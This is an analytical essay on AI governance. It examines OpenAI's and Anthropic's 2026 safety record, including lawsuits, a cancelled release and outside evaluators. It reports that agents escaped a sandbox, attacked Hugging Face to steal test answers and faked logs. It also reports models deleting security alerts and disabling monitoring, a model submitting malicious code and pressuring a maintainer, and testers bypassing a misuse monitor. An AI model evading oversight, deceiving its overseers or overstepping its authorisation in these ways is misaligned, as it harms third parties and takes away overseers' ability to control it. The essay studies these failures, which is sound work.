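In one of the simulated attacks, the model deleted the security alerts it had set off, something the designers had not meant to allow. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that the model rarely acted covertly but was much better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research when told to. It warned that such gains weaken any safety argument that relies mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI had justified omitting the safeguards largely with an argument of this kind.

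OpenAI monitored the model's use inside the company, but only after the model had acted. The company acknowledged that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to meet the framework's standard if it had applied.

The framework affected other work on GPT-5.3-Codex. Testers spent 3,526 hours trying to defeat a monitor that blocks dangerous requests, and OpenAI planned identity checks for people who often made risky ones. The testers found six methods that consistently got past the monitor, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed another way round the safeguards in about ten hours. OpenAI decided not to delay the release because it had other protections, and it promised to fix the weaknesses. Staff were therefore using the process in their daily work, at least against criminal misuse, but the release does not show that the process could stop a launch.

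In May 2025, Anthropic also eased a security rule shortly before the rule applied, but it published a revised policy, so readers could compare the old rule with the new one. OpenAI left its text unchanged and explained in a note what it had meant.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. An agent is an AI system that can carry out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local, which drew partly on an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The agents were in effect trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, and they faked parts of their activity logs.

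OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July and said its AI had acted on its own, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Even so, people at OpenAI were responsible for containing and monitoring the agents. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI itself said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

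The attorney general, Rob Bonta, also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. If so, this resembles the failure at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, where staff had also seen warning signs.

Internal experiments are a good test of what a company does when nobody inspects it. Customers and journalists can try out the safeguards on a public model, but they cannot see how a company tests an unreleased one. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards out of its experiments. That alone does not prove carelessness, because a developer has to switch some safeguards off to find out what a model can do without them. Safety then depends on containment and monitoring. For example, an alert at two in the morning might show that a test agent has contacted a website it has no reason to visit. The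 process is working if the engineer on duty stops the run and managers accept the lost time, but not if nobody responds until Monday.

After the attack, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards at issue in February. The question was reasonable because OpenAI had admitted that its monitoring at the time could not prevent harm. But the attack involved newer, experimental models, and an experiment may not count as the "large-scale internal deployment" that the framework covers. The earlier omission may have contributed to the attack, but the public evidence does not establish that it did.

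### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its network controls, isolation and monitoring. It held back certain larger runs for longer while it set stricter requirements. Those runs were for future versions of Astra, its next major model, and OpenAI restarted a large one on 28 August. OpenAI also extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and testing. These monitors can trigger a security response that interrupts a dangerous action, which the February system could not do.

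Such measures can protect people even when the engineer on duty is not paying attention. In October, however, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Monitoring gives weaker protection if the agents can turn it off. The report also counts in OpenAI's favour, because the company found the problem and published it.

Pausing training was costly, and OpenAI did it without a court order. But it acted just after a public failure, when doing nothing could also have harmed the company. Short and Toffel's finding about promises made under threat is a reason for caution here. OpenAI also still released GPT-6 Astra in early September, despite the pause.

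OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. At a state hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI therefore did more than SB 53 required by announcing it. But Hugging Face already knew about the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret.

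Later that month OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*. A company that has just paid for new safeguards may sincerely think everyone needs them, but it also benefits if the law makes its competitors pay for them.

### Missing risk ratings

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The complaint concerned the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had written to meet its legal duties. In it, OpenAI promised to assign risk tiers to each new model, including for loss of control.

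Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the system cards for the three major releases since May: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its voluntary Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The company said it was "confident" that it was complying with SB 53, and described the legal framework as explaining how its existing practices met particular regulations.

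Anyone can check that the tiers are missing from the system cards, but the claim that this breaks the law is still an allegation. OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them, and outsiders cannot tell whether it did. The same problem arises with New York's hiring audits.

If OpenAI's staff did not use the tiers, OpenAI would have neglected the document the law required while continuing to use the one it wrote voluntarily. That would be a clear case of ceremonial adoption, and it would fit Meyer and Rowan's theory well, because OpenAI wrote the legal document to satisfy outsiders. It would not mean that OpenAI ignored dangerous abilities. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its voluntary framework, and a company that wanted only to reassure people would be unlikely to choose that rating.

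### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta's office opened a formal investigation after the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November it sued the company, asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the conduct that Bonta considers unlawful.

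The complaint is one side's account, and no court has yet tested it. Some of its claims rest on OpenAI's own statements, while others are allegations.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| **OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face** | OpenAI announced it |
| **OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face** | OpenAI's account, as the complaint relates it |
| **OpenAI lost control of agents over 80 times during testing** | The complaint says that OpenAI admitted this to the attorney general's office |
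| **OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs** | Allegation |
| **OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies** | Allegation |
| **OpenAI obstructed the investigation** | Allegation; OpenAI says it has engaged constructively |
| **OpenAI's culture puts growth ahead of safety** | Allegation |

The 80 incidents may include anything from an agent briefly exceeding its instructions to a serious attack, and a company that looks harder will find more. Nobody can use the number to rank companies without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how other developers count such incidents. It is still evidence that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated failure.

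The allegation about internal policies bears most directly on internalisation because, if true, it means OpenAI had decoupled its practice from its written rules. The strongest evidence would be internal messages from before the attack, written when nobody expected a court to read them. Bonta complains that OpenAI has so far answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted copies of messages to outsiders.

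The suit's stated legal grounds are California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the public. SB 53 is not one of them, although a breach of another law can support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. The broader laws fit this case better in some ways, because under nuisance law a court can consider whether the conduct was dangerous, whatever the company had promised.

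*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri as saying that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major developer has identified. Pusateri also told the Associated Press that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions.

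The first part of the answer is a fair complaint about who is being sued, but OpenAI may still have handled badly a problem that all developers share. The second part resembles the defence of employers who pointed to their grievance procedures in discrimination cases. If the court treats OpenAI's reports and framework as proof of care without asking whether they work, other developers will learn that documents are enough. The court could instead ask OpenAI for an example of an experiment it stopped because of those documents.

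### A cancelled release and a resignation

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but shelved it in September after alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. The decision counts against the view that OpenAI always puts growth first. According to Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, the company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation. OpenAI later said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

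A cancelled release is better evidence of internalisation than a policy, because the company gives up something it wanted. It suggests that someone at OpenAI had the authority to stop a launch and that senior managers accepted the decision, as a refused permit does at the chemical plant.

The delay does not prove that OpenAI acted out of commitment to safety. Customers do not want an agent that goes beyond its instructions, so the model may also have been a poor product. OpenAI was under investigation, and another attack would have strengthened the case against it. The delay was also fairly short, since the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

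OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but scored about the same on most alignment tests. According to the system card, it also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. This limits what a strict release standard can achieve, because good test results may not carry over to ordinary use, just as a hospital's performance during an inspection week may not reflect its usual care.

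By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken"; OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, 2026).

Robinson's criticism is important because he led the writing of safety reports and could compare what the tests found with what OpenAI published. He had also given up a senior job, so he probably lost something by criticising the company. But he could not have seen every team's work, and people who leave an organisation are more likely to be unhappy with it than those who stay. His resignation is good evidence of a serious disagreement inside OpenAI, but weaker evidence of how most engineers behave when a test delays their work.

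Robinson's judgement is compatible with the cancelled release. OpenAI may apply strict standards when it decides whether to sell a model and looser ones when its researchers run experiments. The Hugging Face attack came from an experiment, while most public evidence of restraint comes from releases. Similarly, the privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed and the engineers Waldman interviewed described different parts of the same companies. OpenAI's culture may also have begun to change only after July, in which case Robinson's judgement would describe the years before.

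His departure may itself make change harder. A developer whose most committed safety staff resign loses the people most likely to do what the recruits at Tilcsik's agency did and put into practice rules that exist only on paper.

### Anthropic by the same standard

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which ran the model with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

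The institute ran this test, so the failure to contain the model is weak evidence about Anthropic's own engineers. But Anthropic was responsible for how it had trained the model. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", which is unusually blunt for a company describing its own product. However, the institute already knew what had happened and published its own account the same month, so Anthropic could not have kept the incident secret, just as OpenAI could not have after the Hugging Face attack.

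On 12 November, four nonprofit organisations sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents in which models allegedly acted without human control. Two involved Anthropic's models, which allegedly gave Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder and gained access to Georgia vote-count data behind a paywall. The nonprofits cite news reports for both. These incidents partly support OpenAI's claim that the problem extends beyond one company, but they do not establish whether Anthropic detected such conduct sooner than OpenAI did.

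Anthropic also lost a researcher over safety when Jacob Coxon resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports both his warning and the views of Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science. Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk.

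Robinson criticised the culture of the company he had worked for. Coxon's warning was broader. Someone could agree with it even if Anthropic's staff followed every safety procedure, because they might think the whole enterprise too dangerous, so it is weaker evidence about internalisation than Robinson's criticism. Hubinger's estimate shows that a senior employee can take the danger very seriously and still stay. Outsiders cannot learn from Coxon's or Hubinger's beliefs what happens when a safety test threatens a launch date.

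Anthropic's record is mixed. It kept its stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons but dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI never published an equally prominent promise, so counting only broken or withdrawn commitments would make Anthropic look worse for having promised more. It is fairer to compare what each company did with a particular model. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that it has internalised its safety processes than any policy document is for Anthropic.

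Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November added a source of pressure. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company sold about $81 billion of shares and that their price rose 17% on the first day. Within a week the shares had fallen below the offer price, but by 4 December they stood about 45% above it. Managers can now see every day how investors judge the company, and employees who own shares have a direct financial interest in that judgment. The share price could influence decisions about when to release a model, much as published rankings came to influence law schools.

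There is little public evidence so far that the listing changed how Anthropic treats safety. In the weeks before the listing, Anthropic published its assessment of the British test and gave outside evaluators more access, which a company interested only in a smooth sale might have postponed. But these steps may also have helped the sale, because companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about serious risks, and some investors may prefer a developer with a reputation for caution. Better evidence will come when shareholders expect a new model in a particular quarter and a delay would disappoint them.

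### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, both companies agreed to let outside evaluators work much more closely with them. These evaluators could see what a published framework leaves out, such as whether an engineer who received an alert stopped the experiment. The table compares the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) with those in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

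| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Announced** | 15 October | Mid-November |
| **Evaluators** | Six staff members from METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| **Access** | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| **Control over reports** | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require narrow redactions | The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

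METR's terms at Anthropic seem stronger than those OpenAI gives its evaluators, because someone with an employee's access can investigate any question that comes up, while an evaluator with an agreed scope may never see an experiment that went wrong. But OpenAI has invited four organisations, which may notice different things. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish, so METR's terms are not typical of Anthropic's arrangements.

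Outsiders can't easily tell whether a redaction is justified. A company has good reason to remove details that would help someone steal a model or build a weapon, but it could also call an embarrassing fact confidential. Delays matter most just before a launch. If METR found that a team had cut its tests short but published the finding two months after the release, readers would learn about the decision too late to influence it. OpenAI can only request a delay, and how often evaluators grant one will show how independent they are.

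Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners represent a regulator that can order a bank to change, but METR has no such power. The nuclear industry's peer inspectors also lacked legal power, but a regulator backed them. METR's nearest equivalent to that backing is a published report that gives the attorney general evidence that a developer misled the public. Such a report may be useful, but only after the developer has misled the public.

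Close access can also make evaluators less independent. Those who spend months with a company's staff may come to share their assumptions, and they may avoid criticism that would end the arrangement. METR works with both companies, which makes it less dependent on either and lets it compare their practices. Before the new agreement, it was willing to publish unwelcome facts about OpenAI, as when its report on the Hugging Face attack described agents that had faked their logs. It is too early to know whether the companies will tolerate a report that delays an important release.

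### Missing evidence about culture

Leaks and insiders' accounts in the press can reveal decisions that a company would rather hide. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra had shown more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI's public explanation emphasised the second problem. But insiders choose what to tell journalists. For example, a leaked internal message about one rushed test can be authentic and still omit ten tests that the same team completed properly.

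A survey of staff would help with this problem. Nobody has published one that asks ordinary engineers at both companies how they use safety processes, as Kostova and Roth did at multinational companies. Researchers could ask whether engineers have ever stopped an experiment over a safety alert and what happened to them afterwards. They would need to include people who had recently left and withhold the answers from managers.

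Even a careful survey could mislead, as a favourable one did on the Snorre Alpha oil platform. AI researchers know which answers would sound good, and many now own shares that could lose value if the results were bad. Evaluators could compare the answers with records from the work itself, such as the time between an alert and the decision to stop a run.

Researchers also lack several years of data, since OpenAI's new requirements for training date only from August 2026. The fourth test, whether a process survives when outside pressure ends, is not yet possible for either company because the pressure is still increasing. OpenAI's monitoring of experiments may eventually make this test possible. Monitoring slows research and uses computing power that the company could use for training, so managers will have a reason to cut it back once the lawsuit ends and public attention moves on.
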